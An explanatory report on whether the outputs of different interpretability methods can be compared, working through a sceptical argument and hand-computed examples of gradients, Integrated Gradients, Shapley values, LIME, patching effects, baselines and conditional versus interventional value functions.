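# Can the Outputs of Different Interpretability Methods Be Compared?

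## What interpretability methods produce and what comparing them means

Interpretability research tries to work out why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Its methods all start from a neural network but return very different things, such as scores over the words of a prompt, a diagram of a few internal parts, or a dictionary of thousands of patterns. Engineers and auditors often run several methods on one model and want to know whether the results agree, or which result is better. Whether those questions have answers depends on what each method measures and on what "agree" and "better" mean.

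Interpretability methods vary partly for historical reasons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes three threads of research. In one, researchers build models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees. Another developed around large networks and is about why a model made a particular decision. The most recent, mechanistic interpretability, is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. People now compare results from these threads, although researchers designed the methods to answer different questions.

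### The network and its parts

A neural network is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write it as a chain of vectors that starts with the input and ends with the output. Each layer applies its own function to the previous vector to produce the next one. The vectors between the input and the output are the network's activations, and interpretability is hard because nobody assigns them meanings.

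A classifier or language model produces one raw score, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Equal changes in logits do not generally produce equal changes in probability. With two options, widening the gap between their logits from 0 to 2 raises the favoured option's probability from 50% to 88%, while widening it from 2 to 4 adds only another ten percentage points. A contribution of 2 is therefore hard to interpret unless its scale is stated.

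Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token through its layers. For each token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give to other tokens, then brings over a weighted mix of information from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the heads as writing to a shared running vector, the residual stream. The heads and the layers' other main blocks, the multi-layer perceptrons, all add their outputs to this vector. Because the outputs add up, a researcher can replace one head's contribution with another and see what changes downstream.

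### What the methods return

An attribution method scores each input feature by how much it mattered to a single prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents the model as a function that maps an input with *d* features to one logit, and the method's output as a vector of *d* attribution scores. For a loan model with the features salary, debt and past bankruptcy, that vector might be (+0.8, −0.5, −1.1), meaning that salary raised the approval score and the other two lowered it. LIME gets its scores by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Some methods return a subset of the input instead of scores, such as five words of a film review. Keeping only the few highest-scoring features turns a vector of scores into such a subset.

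A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose is responsible for a task. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic methods, uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". To find the attention heads responsible, a researcher can use activation patching, which means running the model on this sentence while setting one head's output to the value it takes on a different sentence, such as one with the names changed. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" changes a lot, the head is a candidate for the circuit. The result is a graph, often derived from a list of scores over components.

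Heads and neurons may be the wrong units, however, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers can get other units by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. The dictionary can have millions of entries. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations and has a strength on each input. The features have no labels at first, so a person or a language model names them by looking at the texts on which they are active.

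A researcher can also start by naming a variable the model might use, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and then search the activations for something that plays that role. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a subspace of the activations. To test a subspace, the researcher takes its value from one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as it should if the subspace encodes the variable. A simpler method is the probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

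These outputs take different forms, including a vector over words, a graph, a dictionary, and a labeled subspace.

### Three things people call comparison

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation tools at work, and 24 said that importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. On this view, if SHAP gives salary a score of 0.3 and LIME gives it 0.6, we can't subtract one score from the other or conclude that salary is twice as important under LIME. Their reason was that LIME outputs the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values sum to the probability of the predicted class. (Strictly, SHAP values sum to the gap between the model's output and its output at a baseline, the reference against which a method measures contributions.) The sample was small and came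 from American technology and financial firms, but the reason they gave does not depend on who was interviewed.

The same people still compared the outputs, but more coarsely. Of the 25, 21 looked at whether two methods pick out the same top features, usually the first five or ten. Eighteen cared about the order of those features and 19 about whether the signs match. Sixteen checked the order of particular pairs, such as salary and credit score. These are comparisons by ranking or by selected set. Circuits can be compared in a similar way, by counting the connections that two proposed circuits share. Such comparisons matter in practice because 21 of the 25 said they often ran into disagreements between methods.

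The remaining sense of comparison is indirect: both outputs go through the same outside test, and the results are compared. One such test deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's confidence falls. A method does better if deleting its chosen words causes the larger fall. Both outputs must first be in a form the test accepts, which for attribution scores usually means keeping only a chosen number of the top-scoring words.

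Suppose a shop sells a 5-gram jar of saffron for €12, a 2-kilogram melon for €4 and a 1-kilogram bag of rice for €3. Subtracting a weight from a price is meaningless, but we can compare how price and weight rank the goods. Both put the melon above the rice, but they disagree about the saffron. We can also test which one better predicts a third quantity. Weight, for example, is much better at predicting the cost of posting the goods by weight. So measures that can't be subtracted can still be compared in these other two ways, though the comparisons may not be very useful. The agreement about the melon and the rice may be a coincidence, and the result of the test depends on what is being predicted, since price would better predict how much to insure the parcels for.

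Philosophers draw a related distinction between lacking a common unit and being incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) describes how the ancient Greeks, who had no irrational numbers, could find no common unit for the side and the diagonal of a square. They could still see that the diagonal is longer. The square is an easier case than the shop, though, because its side and diagonal are both lengths.

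### The sceptical argument

That difference between the square and the shop is where doubts about comparing interpretability methods begin. Several authors supply parts of the case, which runs as follows when put together:

1. Comparing two outputs requires a shared target quantity, that is, one exact quantity that both sets of numbers are meant to measure.
2. Different interpretability methods have different target quantities.
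3. No neutral rule converts one of these quantities into another.
4. So a comparison between the outputs of different methods has no definite answer.

The demand for a shared quantity has support outside machine learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers treat comparison as a relation with three places, in which A compares with B *with respect to* some consideration V. Some of them hold that a comparison makes no sense without V. The entry's example is that the number four and the colour blue can't be compared for tastiness. Joshi and colleagues make a parallel point about interpretability. They argue that papers use words like "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for different estimands, the statistical term for target quantities, which makes results hard to compare across papers. In this report, two scores are commensurable when they measure the same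 target quantity.

To argue that the target quantities differ, Joshi and colleagues go through each family of methods. Attribution scores measure how sensitive the output is to the input near one point, or what a feature contributes relative to a baseline the analyst picked. Activation patching measures how replacing an internal state affects the output. A probe measures whether a simple boundary separates activations that go with a concept from those that do not. An SAE finds the set of features that best reconstructs the activations under a sparsity constraint. These quantities differ by definition, so more data would not make them converge.

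Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that even methods within one family, such as SHAP, LIME and their relatives, do not all address the same question about which features are important. They regard an explanation as a summary statistic of a function, much as a mean or a median summarises a set of incomes. They contrast attribution methods with the definitions of computability that mathematicians proposed in the 1930s. Those definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they all captured one idea. Attribution methods give very different explanations, so Bordt and colleagues conclude that they cannot all be formalising the same intuitive concept. This inference is a little quick on its own, because two noisy estimates of one quantity can also differ, but it is stronger when the methods' definitions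 are considered too. Sarpong and Commey trace an attribution method's scores to choices that users rarely see, including what the model outputs when a feature is absent (the value function), which baseline to measure from, and how wide a neighbourhood of the input counts as "local".

The sceptic holds that any rule for converting LIME's scores into SHAP's would have to favour one method's assumptions. Euros convert into dollars at a market rate, but they convert into kilograms only through a price per kilogram, which differs for saffron and rice, and the sceptic thinks LIME and SHAP are like euros and kilograms. Sarpong and Commey come close to this view when they write that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is "usually ill-posed", since it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. An axiom here is a property one might want the scores to have, such as adding up to the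 change from the baseline. The word "usually" matters because the same survey lists pairs of methods that look different but compute the same thing under stated conditions, and the sceptic's objection does not apply to those pairs.

The significance of the sceptic's conclusion that outputs cannot be compared depends on the kind of comparison. Nearly all of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees already believed that raw scores from different methods cannot be meaningfully subtracted. Extending the conclusion to rankings and outside tests would undercut a good deal of published research, including every leaderboard of interpretability methods.

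### The reply from outside tests

People who build such leaderboards can accept that comparison needs a shared quantity and that the methods lack one, but they answer that the test supplies it. The test scores the circuits that each method finds, so nobody has to convert one method's circuit into another's. Mueller and colleagues object that researchers tend to evaluate new methods with ad hoc metrics, so they fix in advance the tasks, the models, the altered inputs used for patching, and the measure of success. A proposed circuit scores well if patching everything outside it barely changes the model's predictions. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the benchmark "enables meaningful comparisons".

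*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) puts a more general version of this view into mathematics. An interpretability task, on this account, consists of a distribution over questions about the model (such as what it would output if a given activation were zero), a class of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. Each explanation predicts an answer to every question, and its loss is the average error of those predictions:

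loss(explanation) = average over questions of error(true answer, predicted answer)

Once a researcher has fixed all three ingredients, the network and the task determine which explanation has the lowest loss. If several tie, the proper result is the whole tied set. The paper recognises problems with current practice, and takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It also acknowledges that no choice of ingredients is correct independently of the researcher's purpose, and that a researcher can choose ingredients under which a favourite explanation wins. To address this, it requires researchers to report their choice.

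To the sceptic, that concession only moves the problem from the methods to the tests. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does, can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of their examples are easy to work by hand. Sufficiency keeps only the selected words and measures how far the model's confidence drops, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness deletes the selected words instead, so there a large drop is good. Take an invented sentiment model that is 90% confident that the review "great, not bad" is positive, and two explanations that each select one word:

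| Selected word | Confidence with only that word | Drop (sufficiency) | Confidence without that word | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 90% | 0 points | 80% | 10 points |
| not | 40% | 50 points | 50% | 40 points |

Sufficiency prefers "great" and comprehensiveness prefers "not". Both tests are reasonable, and both give a perfectly definite answer.

Shanklin and colleagues still support testing. They think how people use an explanation can justify some choices of test over others, and they try the idea on American credit law, which requires lenders that refuse a loan to state their principal reasons. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for selecting those reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of its choices and left others open.

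## What quantity each method's scores measure

Two premises of the sceptical argument are about formulas: that different methods have different target quantities, and that no neutral rule converts one quantity into another. We can check both by writing the formulas down and working through them on a function small enough to do by hand:

f(x1, x2) = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2

Let f = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2 be the logit that a model gives to approving a loan, where x1 is the applicant's monthly salary in thousands of euros and x2 is the number of loans the applicant already has. Because of the product term, an existing loan does less harm to an applicant with a higher salary. At the input (2, 1), the three terms are 6, −2 and 2, so f = 6. This section always uses the baseline (0, 0), where f = 0. A different baseline would change most of the scores below.

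### Six scores for one prediction

The gradient is the slope of the output in one feature while the others stay fixed:

gradient of feature i = ∂f/∂xi

The two slopes are 3 + x2 and −2 + x1, so the gradient at (2, 1) is (4, 0). An extra thousand euros of salary would add 4 logits, and one more loan would make no difference.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

gradient times input of feature i = xi · ∂f/∂xi

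This gives (2 × 4, 1 × 0) = (8, 0). *Not Just A Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. Occlusion measures that change directly, by rerunning the model with one feature at its baseline:

occlusion of feature i = f(x) − f(x with xi at its baseline)

Without the salary, f(0, 1) = −2, so the salary scores 6 − (−2) = 8. Without the loan, f(2, 0) = 6, so the loan scores 6 − 6 = 0. Occlusion therefore also gives (8, 0). The estimate is exact here because f changes linearly with each feature when the other is fixed.

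These scores add up to 8, although f rises by only 6 between the baseline and the input. The extra 2 comes from counting the product term twice. That term is zero when either feature is zero, so occlusion includes its full value in the scores for both salary (6 + 2 = 8) and the loan (−2 + 2 = 0).

Integrated Gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids the double count. It averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, then multiplies by the distance the feature travels:

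IG of feature i = (xi − bi) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (b + α(x − b)) dα

In the example, the line passes through the points (2α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. Along this line, the slope with respect to salary is 3 + α, which averages 3.5, and the slope with respect to loans is −2 + 2α, which averages −1. Multiplying these averages by the changes in salary and loans, 2 and 1, gives the scores (7, −1). The scores sum to 6, which is the whole change in the model's output from the baseline. Researchers call this property completeness.

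The Shapley value also satisfies completeness, but it switches features on one at a time and averages over every order in which that could happen. For d features,

Shapley value of feature i = Σ over sets S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of features in S and v(S) is the value function, the model's output when only the features in S count as present. The version used here leaves absent features at the baseline, which Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call Baseline Shapley. If salary comes first it adds 6, and the loan then adds 0. If the loan comes first it adds −2, and salary then adds 8. The averages are (7, −1), the same as for IG, because both methods split the product term evenly.

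LIME also switches features on and off, but then fits a linear model to the results. Let z1 and z2 be switches that equal 1 when a feature is present and 0 when it is at its baseline. LIME chooses c0, c1 and c2 to minimise

Σ over all settings z of w(z) · [v(z) − c0 − c1z1 − c2z2]²

The weight w(z) is larger for settings closer to the real input, and LIME usually adds a penalty that favours explanations with few features. The four outputs to fit are 0 with nothing present, 6 with salary alone, −2 with the loan alone and 6 with both. No linear model passes through all four, so the weights matter. If we drop the penalty and let each missing feature multiply the weight by r, the coefficients are

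c1 = 6 + 2/(1 + r) and c2 = −2 + 2/(1 + r)

With r = 1/2, the LIME coefficients are about (7.33, −0.67). With r = 1 they are (7, −1), the same as the Shapley values, and as r approaches 0 they approach the occlusion scores, (8, 0). A LIME coefficient is thus an average effect of switching a feature on, and the average depends on the weights the user chooses.

### Changing the units of a feature

The gradient is measured in output per unit of the feature, here logits per thousand euros for salary and logits per loan for loans. The two entries of a single gradient therefore have different units, and their ranking depends on the units used to record the data. The other five scores are in logits, though LIME's coefficients would also be slopes if its linear model were fitted to the feature values instead of on-off switches.

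For an applicant at (1, 1), the gradient is (4, −1), so salary looks four times as important as the loan. Recording salary in tens of euros, a hundredth of the old unit, changes the applicant's salary to 100 and the gradient to (0.04, −1), but the model's predictions stay the same. The loan now looks 25 times as important as salary. Gradient times input gives (4, −1) in both cases, since 100 × 0.04 = 4. Images mostly avoid this problem because every pixel has the same unit.

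Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the score independent of a feature's scale but not of its zero point. Sundararajan and Najmi want scores to stay the same when either changes, a property they call affine scale invariance, and their example is a model that takes temperature as a feature. If the model's logit rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, gradient times input gives 20 at 20 °C. In Fahrenheit the same temperature is 68 and the slope is 5/9, so the score is about 38. IG with the freezing point as its baseline gives 20 on either scale, provided that the baseline is converted from 0 to 32 along with the input.

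The gradient is still a valid measure of slope, even when another method ranks the inputs differently. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The gradient, (1.05, 10), correctly shows that an extra dollar would add more to the predicted capital if put into the second investment. Gradient times input gives $105,000 and $10,000, which correctly shows that most of the predicted capital comes from the first. The two methods rank the investments in opposite orders because they measure different quantities.

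*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) shows the same split in simulations with trained networks. When an outcome increased linearly with a feature, the gradient was close to 1 for every case, whatever the feature's value. For continuous features, its correlation with each feature's true contribution varied widely around zero. But when effects were linear, the gradient separated ten relevant features from ten irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Testing it on only one of these tasks would give a misleading idea of its quality.

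### Attention weights and patching effects

An attention weight measures the share of a head's attention that goes to a token, not the token's effect on the output. A head's weights come from a softmax over the tokens it can read from, so they are positive, sum to one and have no unit. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and 0.1 on another, and that the information from these tokens would add 0.1 and 5 logits respectively at full weight. The tokens then contribute 0.09 and 0.5 logits, so the token with a tenth of the attention accounts for most of the effect. The weights would be the same even if the head had no effect on the output. Sarpong and Commey cite further work in which quite different attention weights left a model's predictions nearly unchanged, so the output does not uniquely determine the weights.

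Activation patching, by contrast, measures an effect on the output:

patching effect = logit difference after patching − logit difference before

If a model prefers "Mary" to "John" by 3 logits, and patching one head reduces the gap to 1, the effect is −2 logits. This is the same calculation as occlusion, with the sign reversed. If x1 and x2 were the activations of two heads and f were the logit difference, replacing x1 with 0, its value on another prompt, would change f from 6 to −2, an effect of −8.

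Still, a patching effect for a head and an IG score for a word are not commensurable just because both are in logits. They describe different parts of the computation, and one swaps in a value from another input while the other averages slopes. Physicists measure both torque and energy in newton-metres, and nobody subtracts one from the other. (Scores for whole circuits raise further questions, which come later.)

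### Explaining a logit or a probability

All these formulas are applied to a chosen output, which for a classifier could be a logit or a probability. Koenen and Wright write that most attribution methods ignore the final layer that computes class probabilities, but Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, found that some implementations of Grad-CAM use logits and others use probabilities. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer to draw a coarse heatmap over an image.

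To see how much the choice matters, give the option of refusing the loan a constant logit of 0. The probability of approval is then 1/(1 + e^−f), or 99.75% at f = 6, and the scores at (2, 1) are:

| Method | Explaining the logit | Explaining the probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (4, 0) | (0.010, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (8, 0) | (0.020, 0) |
| Occlusion | (8, 0) | (0.878, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (7, −1) | (0.646, −0.149) |
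| Shapley value | (7, −1) | (0.688, −0.190) |

The model's predicted probability is already close to 1, so a small change in salary barely moves it and the gradient is nearly zero. Removing the salary lowers the probability to 12%, and occlusion measures this drop. The two methods' scores, which were identical for the logit, now differ by a factor of more than forty. IG and Shapley scores no longer match either, because the softmax makes the function nonlinear between the baseline and the input.

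For any number of options, the formula that Lerma and Lucas derive amounts to

∂pc/∂x = pc · (∂zc/∂x − Σ over i of pi · ∂zi/∂x)

where zi and pi are the logit and the probability of option i. The slope of a probability therefore depends on how fast that option's logit rises compared with the weighted average of all the logits. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount has a large slope in each logit and no effect on any probability. Two networks can then make identical predictions and still have very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by adding one term, which depends on a single position in a late layer, to every logit of an image classifier. The probabilities and their heatmaps stayed the same while the logit heatmaps became badly distorted. A logit difference is immune to this trick because the added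 term cancels, which is a good reason to measure patching effects that way.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) has a matching theorem for Grad-CAM. Before the final step that removes negative values, the heatmap for a class's probability is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's logit heatmap and those of the other classes. An image region that supports the class and a rival equally therefore adds nothing to the difference between those two.

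There is no settled convention for choosing between probabilities and logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, especially for IG, but suggest logits for Grad-CAM because its gradients tend to vanish when the model is confident. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests whether methods find a trigger planted in the input, found instead that methods of Grad-CAM's type did better on probabilities and methods of IG's type did better on logits. A ranking of the two types can therefore depend on whether probabilities or logits are used, which is not part of either method's formula.

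### Methods that provably coincide

Some differently named methods do measure the same thing. The clearest case is KernelSHAP, which fits a linear model to on-off switches as LIME does, but with these weights:

w(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

Here k is the number of features present and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that the resulting coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The thesis *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) reformulates their definitions and proves the result formally.

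In the loan example, the weight is infinite when no features or all features are present, so the fit must pass through 0 and 6 exactly, which forces c0 = 0 and c1 + c2 = 6. The two remaining settings have equal weight, so c1 and c2 are the values that minimise (6 − c1)² + (−2 − c2)² under that constraint, which are 7 and −1. The theorem requires that the regression and the Shapley values use the same value function, and that the regression uses every possible setting of the switches and no penalty term. There are 2^d settings, so software usually samples them and returns an estimate of the Shapley values. LIME's own weights don't produce Shapley values, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) shows that LIME's weights assign non-linear effects to features differently.

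Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can give the same scores as gradient times input, although it calculates them differently. It passes the output backwards through the network, dividing each neuron's amount among its inputs in proportion to what each one added to the neuron's weighted sum. The LRP-epsilon version adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For example, if a neuron's inputs contribute 3 and 1 and its bias (a constant term) is −2, the sum is 2. The neuron then applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its output is also 2. LRP-epsilon gives the inputs scores of 2 × 3/2 = 3 and 2 × 1/2 = 1. Gradient times input also gives 3 and 1, because the slope of a ReLU at a positive number is 1.

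Ancona and colleagues proved that this equality holds for entire networks whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. It fails for S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, because their ratio of output to input is not their slope. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without biases, but the proof allows biases as long as LRP counts them in the weighted sum. If LRP leaves out the bias of −2 in the example, the inputs get 1.5 and 0.5, which no longer match gradient times input.

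DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule resembles IG more closely. Both use average slopes between a baseline and the input, but DeepLIFT takes the average separately at each nonlinear function and multiplies the results, which saves a lot of computation. Multiplying averages generally gives a different result from averaging products, so Ancona and colleagues call DeepLIFT an approximation of IG. They found the two methods highly correlated on most of their image and text models, but not on a recurrent network that multiplies activations together. On that network, DeepLIFT's scores can fail to add up to the change in output.

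The quantity DeepLIFT measures depends partly on how the network is wired, while the quantity IG measures depends only on the function the network computes. For example, for the network y = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − x2), with input (3, 1) and baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT gives (2, −1) and IG gives (1.5, −0.5). For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x1 − 1 − x2) is the same function with one fewer ReLU, and on that version DeepLIFT also gives (1.5, −0.5). Sundararajan and colleagues consider this dependence on wiring a fundamental weakness, though it might not matter to someone studying the wiring itself.

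The difference disappears in ReLU networks with no biases when the baseline is zero. Doubling the input of such a network doubles every activation and the output, so the slopes stay the same along the line from zero to the input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) use this in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* to prove that IG equals gradient times input in these networks. Ancona and colleagues' results then imply that LRP-epsilon and DeepLIFT-Rescale give the same scores too. The output has to be a logit, because softmax breaks the proportionality. Hesse and colleagues report that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two applications they tried. This argument does not cover transformers, because attention multiplies activations together, and Sarpong and Commey warn against assuming that the link between DeepLIFT and IG carries over to them.

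Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* that IG and the Shapley value agree on any sum of smooth one-feature functions and plain products of different features. The loan function has that form. If x1x2 is replaced with x1x2², Shapley still gives (7, −1) at the same input and baseline, but IG gives (6.67, −0.67). Gradient times input and occlusion also stop agreeing, giving (8, 2) and (8, 0) respectively.

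The differences between IG and Shapley values can be larger. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, at (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x1, which is the smaller number at every point along the straight line from zero. Shapley gives each feature half the credit, since the output stays at zero until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". In Feng and colleagues' simulations with ReLU networks, the differences were "not excessively big", but they tried only two models, with five and eight features.

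### Which scores convert into which

Equal scores on one input don't show that two methods measure the same quantity. At (2, 1), the loan function f and the function g(x1, x2) = 4x1 both have the gradient (4, 0), and both get (8, 0) from gradient times input and from occlusion. But IG and Shapley give (8, 0) for g and (7, −1) for f. No formula can convert gradient, gradient times input or occlusion scores into IG or Shapley scores, because it would have to turn the same scores into two different results. IG and Shapley scores can't be converted into occlusion scores either, because 3.5x1 − x2 has the same IG and Shapley scores as f, (7, −1), but its occlusion scores are (7, −1) instead of (8, 0). Shapley scores can't be converted into IG scores, because the version of f with x1x2² has the same Shapley values as f but different IG scores.

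Some scores can be converted into others. Anyone who knows the input can convert a gradient into gradient times input, and can convert it back for features that are not zero. Converting logit gradients into probability gradients requires the gradients and probabilities of all the options. Converting an attention weight into a contribution to the output requires measuring the downstream effect of the head's information, and most of the information in the converted score then comes from that measurement.

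The remaining pairs need no conversion because both methods measure the same target quantity. KernelSHAP and the exact Shapley value do so for every model, given the same value function. LRP-epsilon and gradient times input do so on ReLU networks, under the rule about biases above, and DeepLIFT-Rescale and IG also measure that quantity when there are no biases and the baseline is zero. IG and Baseline Shapley measure the same quantity on sums of one-feature functions and on plain products. The sceptic's second and third premises are therefore false as universal claims, but they hold for most pairs of methods on most networks in use. Someone with access to the model can always run both methods, but this gives two scores without a rule for converting one into the other.

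## Baselines and the meaning of an absent feature

A feature's contribution is always relative to an alternative value. If a salary of €2,000 a month added 7 logits to an application's score, that is the difference from some other salary, which has been zero in the loan example. IG and Shapley values both divide f(x) − f(b), the change in output from the baseline b, among the features, so a new baseline can change both the total and how the methods divide it.

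### From no loans to two loans

With the same model, f = 3x1 − 2x2 + x1x2, and the same applicant at (2, 1), we can replace the baseline (0, 0) with (0, 2), which represents someone with no salary and two loans. The output at this baseline is −4, so there are now 10 logits to divide between the two features instead of 6.

For IG, the line from the baseline to the input is (2α, 2 − α). The slope with respect to salary is 5 − α, which averages 4.5. Salary rises by 2, so it scores 4.5 × 2 = 9. The slope with respect to loans averages −1, as before, but the number of loans now falls by one along the line instead of rising by one, so the loan scores (−1) × (−1) = 1.

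Shapley values again agree with IG. If salary comes first, it adds 10 and the loan adds 0. If the loan comes first, it adds 2 and salary adds 8. The averages are 9 for salary and 1 for the loan, compared with 7 and −1 under the old baseline.

The loan's score has changed sign although the model and the applicant are the same. Both scores are right, because having one loan is worse than having none and better than having two. Each baseline asks a different question about the applicant:

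| Baseline | Why does this applicant score higher than someone with... | Salary, loan |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no salary and no loans? | 7, −1 |
| (0, 2) | no salary and two loans? | 9, 1 |
| (0, 1) | no salary and the same single loan? | 8, 0 |

In the last row, the loan scores zero because the baseline and the applicant have the same number of loans. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest using this deliberately. When a bank explains a refusal, it can set the baseline to the applicant's values for features they can't change, such as age, so that only changeable features get a score.

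### Averaging over a reference distribution

A single baseline may describe nobody, or nobody relevant. The alternative is to draw many baselines from a reference distribution D, such as the bank's past applicants, and average. With S again the set of present features, the two value functions are

fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

interventional: v(S) = average over x′ drawn from D of f(x_S, x′_rest)

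Both versions keep the applicant's values for the features in S and take the rest from the baseline b or from a randomly drawn person x′. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal".

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that interventional Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values computed separately for each baseline. Suppose half the past applicants are at (0, 0) and half at (2, 2). The first baseline gives (7, −1) and the second gives (0, 0), so the interventional scores are (3.5, −0.5). Using the average applicant, (1, 1), as a single baseline gives (4, 0) instead. The two results would match for a linear model, but the loan model has a product term.

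With a reference distribution, a feature's score depends on how unusual its value is. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of f = x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), where each feature is independently either 1 or 2. If 90% of people have x1 = 2 and 10% have x2 = 2, the scores are 0.1 and 0.9, although the model treats the two features identically. They count this as a violation of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the result is sensible, because the value further from its mean does more to explain why the output differs from the average. The reply is convincing if the goal is to explain why this case is unusual, but finding out how the model weighs its inputs would require a different score.

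It also matters whether the values for the absent features all come from one person or each come from a different person. Take f = x1x2, with (0, 0) and (1, 1) equally common and no other combinations. Drawing both values from the same person gives an average output of 0.5. Drawing each value separately also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average to 0.25. The scores at (1, 1) then sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

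### When features depend on each other

The interventional value function fills in the absent features without regard to the present ones. The conditional value function fills them in only from people who share the present features:

conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over people with X_S = x_S

If the features are independent, people who share the applicant's salary have the same distribution of loans as everyone else, so both value functions average the same outputs and give the same Shapley values. Both also give zeros for a model with a constant output, even when its features are dependent. Sarpong and Commey's claim that the two agree only under independence is therefore slightly too strong.

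Janzing and colleagues show how they can differ. Let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them always be equal. The model returns x1 and ignores x2. For the input (1, 1), the two value functions are:

| | Nothing present | x1 only | x2 only | Both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25, 0.25 |

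They differ only when x2 alone is present. Everyone with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so the conditional average is 1, and x2 gets half the credit even though the model ignores it. The effect is smaller when the features are less dependent. If 90% of people with x2 = 1 have x1 = 1, and each feature is still 1 half the time, the conditional scores are (0.3, 0.2).

Janzing and colleagues consider the conditional version a mistake. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the program. A person's salary and debts may be related, but we can enter any salary with any debt and see what the program does. If we set some inputs, let the others vary as usual, and average the outputs, we get the interventional average. This requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that inputs determine the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional averages and used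 interventional ones as an approximation, so on this view the approximation was better than the definition. Sundararajan and Najmi add that if a rule forbids a model from using a feature, conditional scores may suggest that the model uses it even when it doesn't.

One argument for conditional values is that interventional values depend on inputs that may never occur, such as (0, 1) in the example. A trained network's output on such inputs is largely an accident of training. A second model that returns x2 instead of x1 gives the same output as the first for every person who exists, yet the interventional scores are (0.5, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.5) for the second. The conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25) for both, so someone who cares only about how the model behaves on real people could reasonably prefer them. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*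 (2023) also cites an argument by Aas, Jullum and colleagues that only the conditional approach is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. That argument applies if v(S) is meant to be the expected output given what we know about a person, which Janzing and colleagues dispute.

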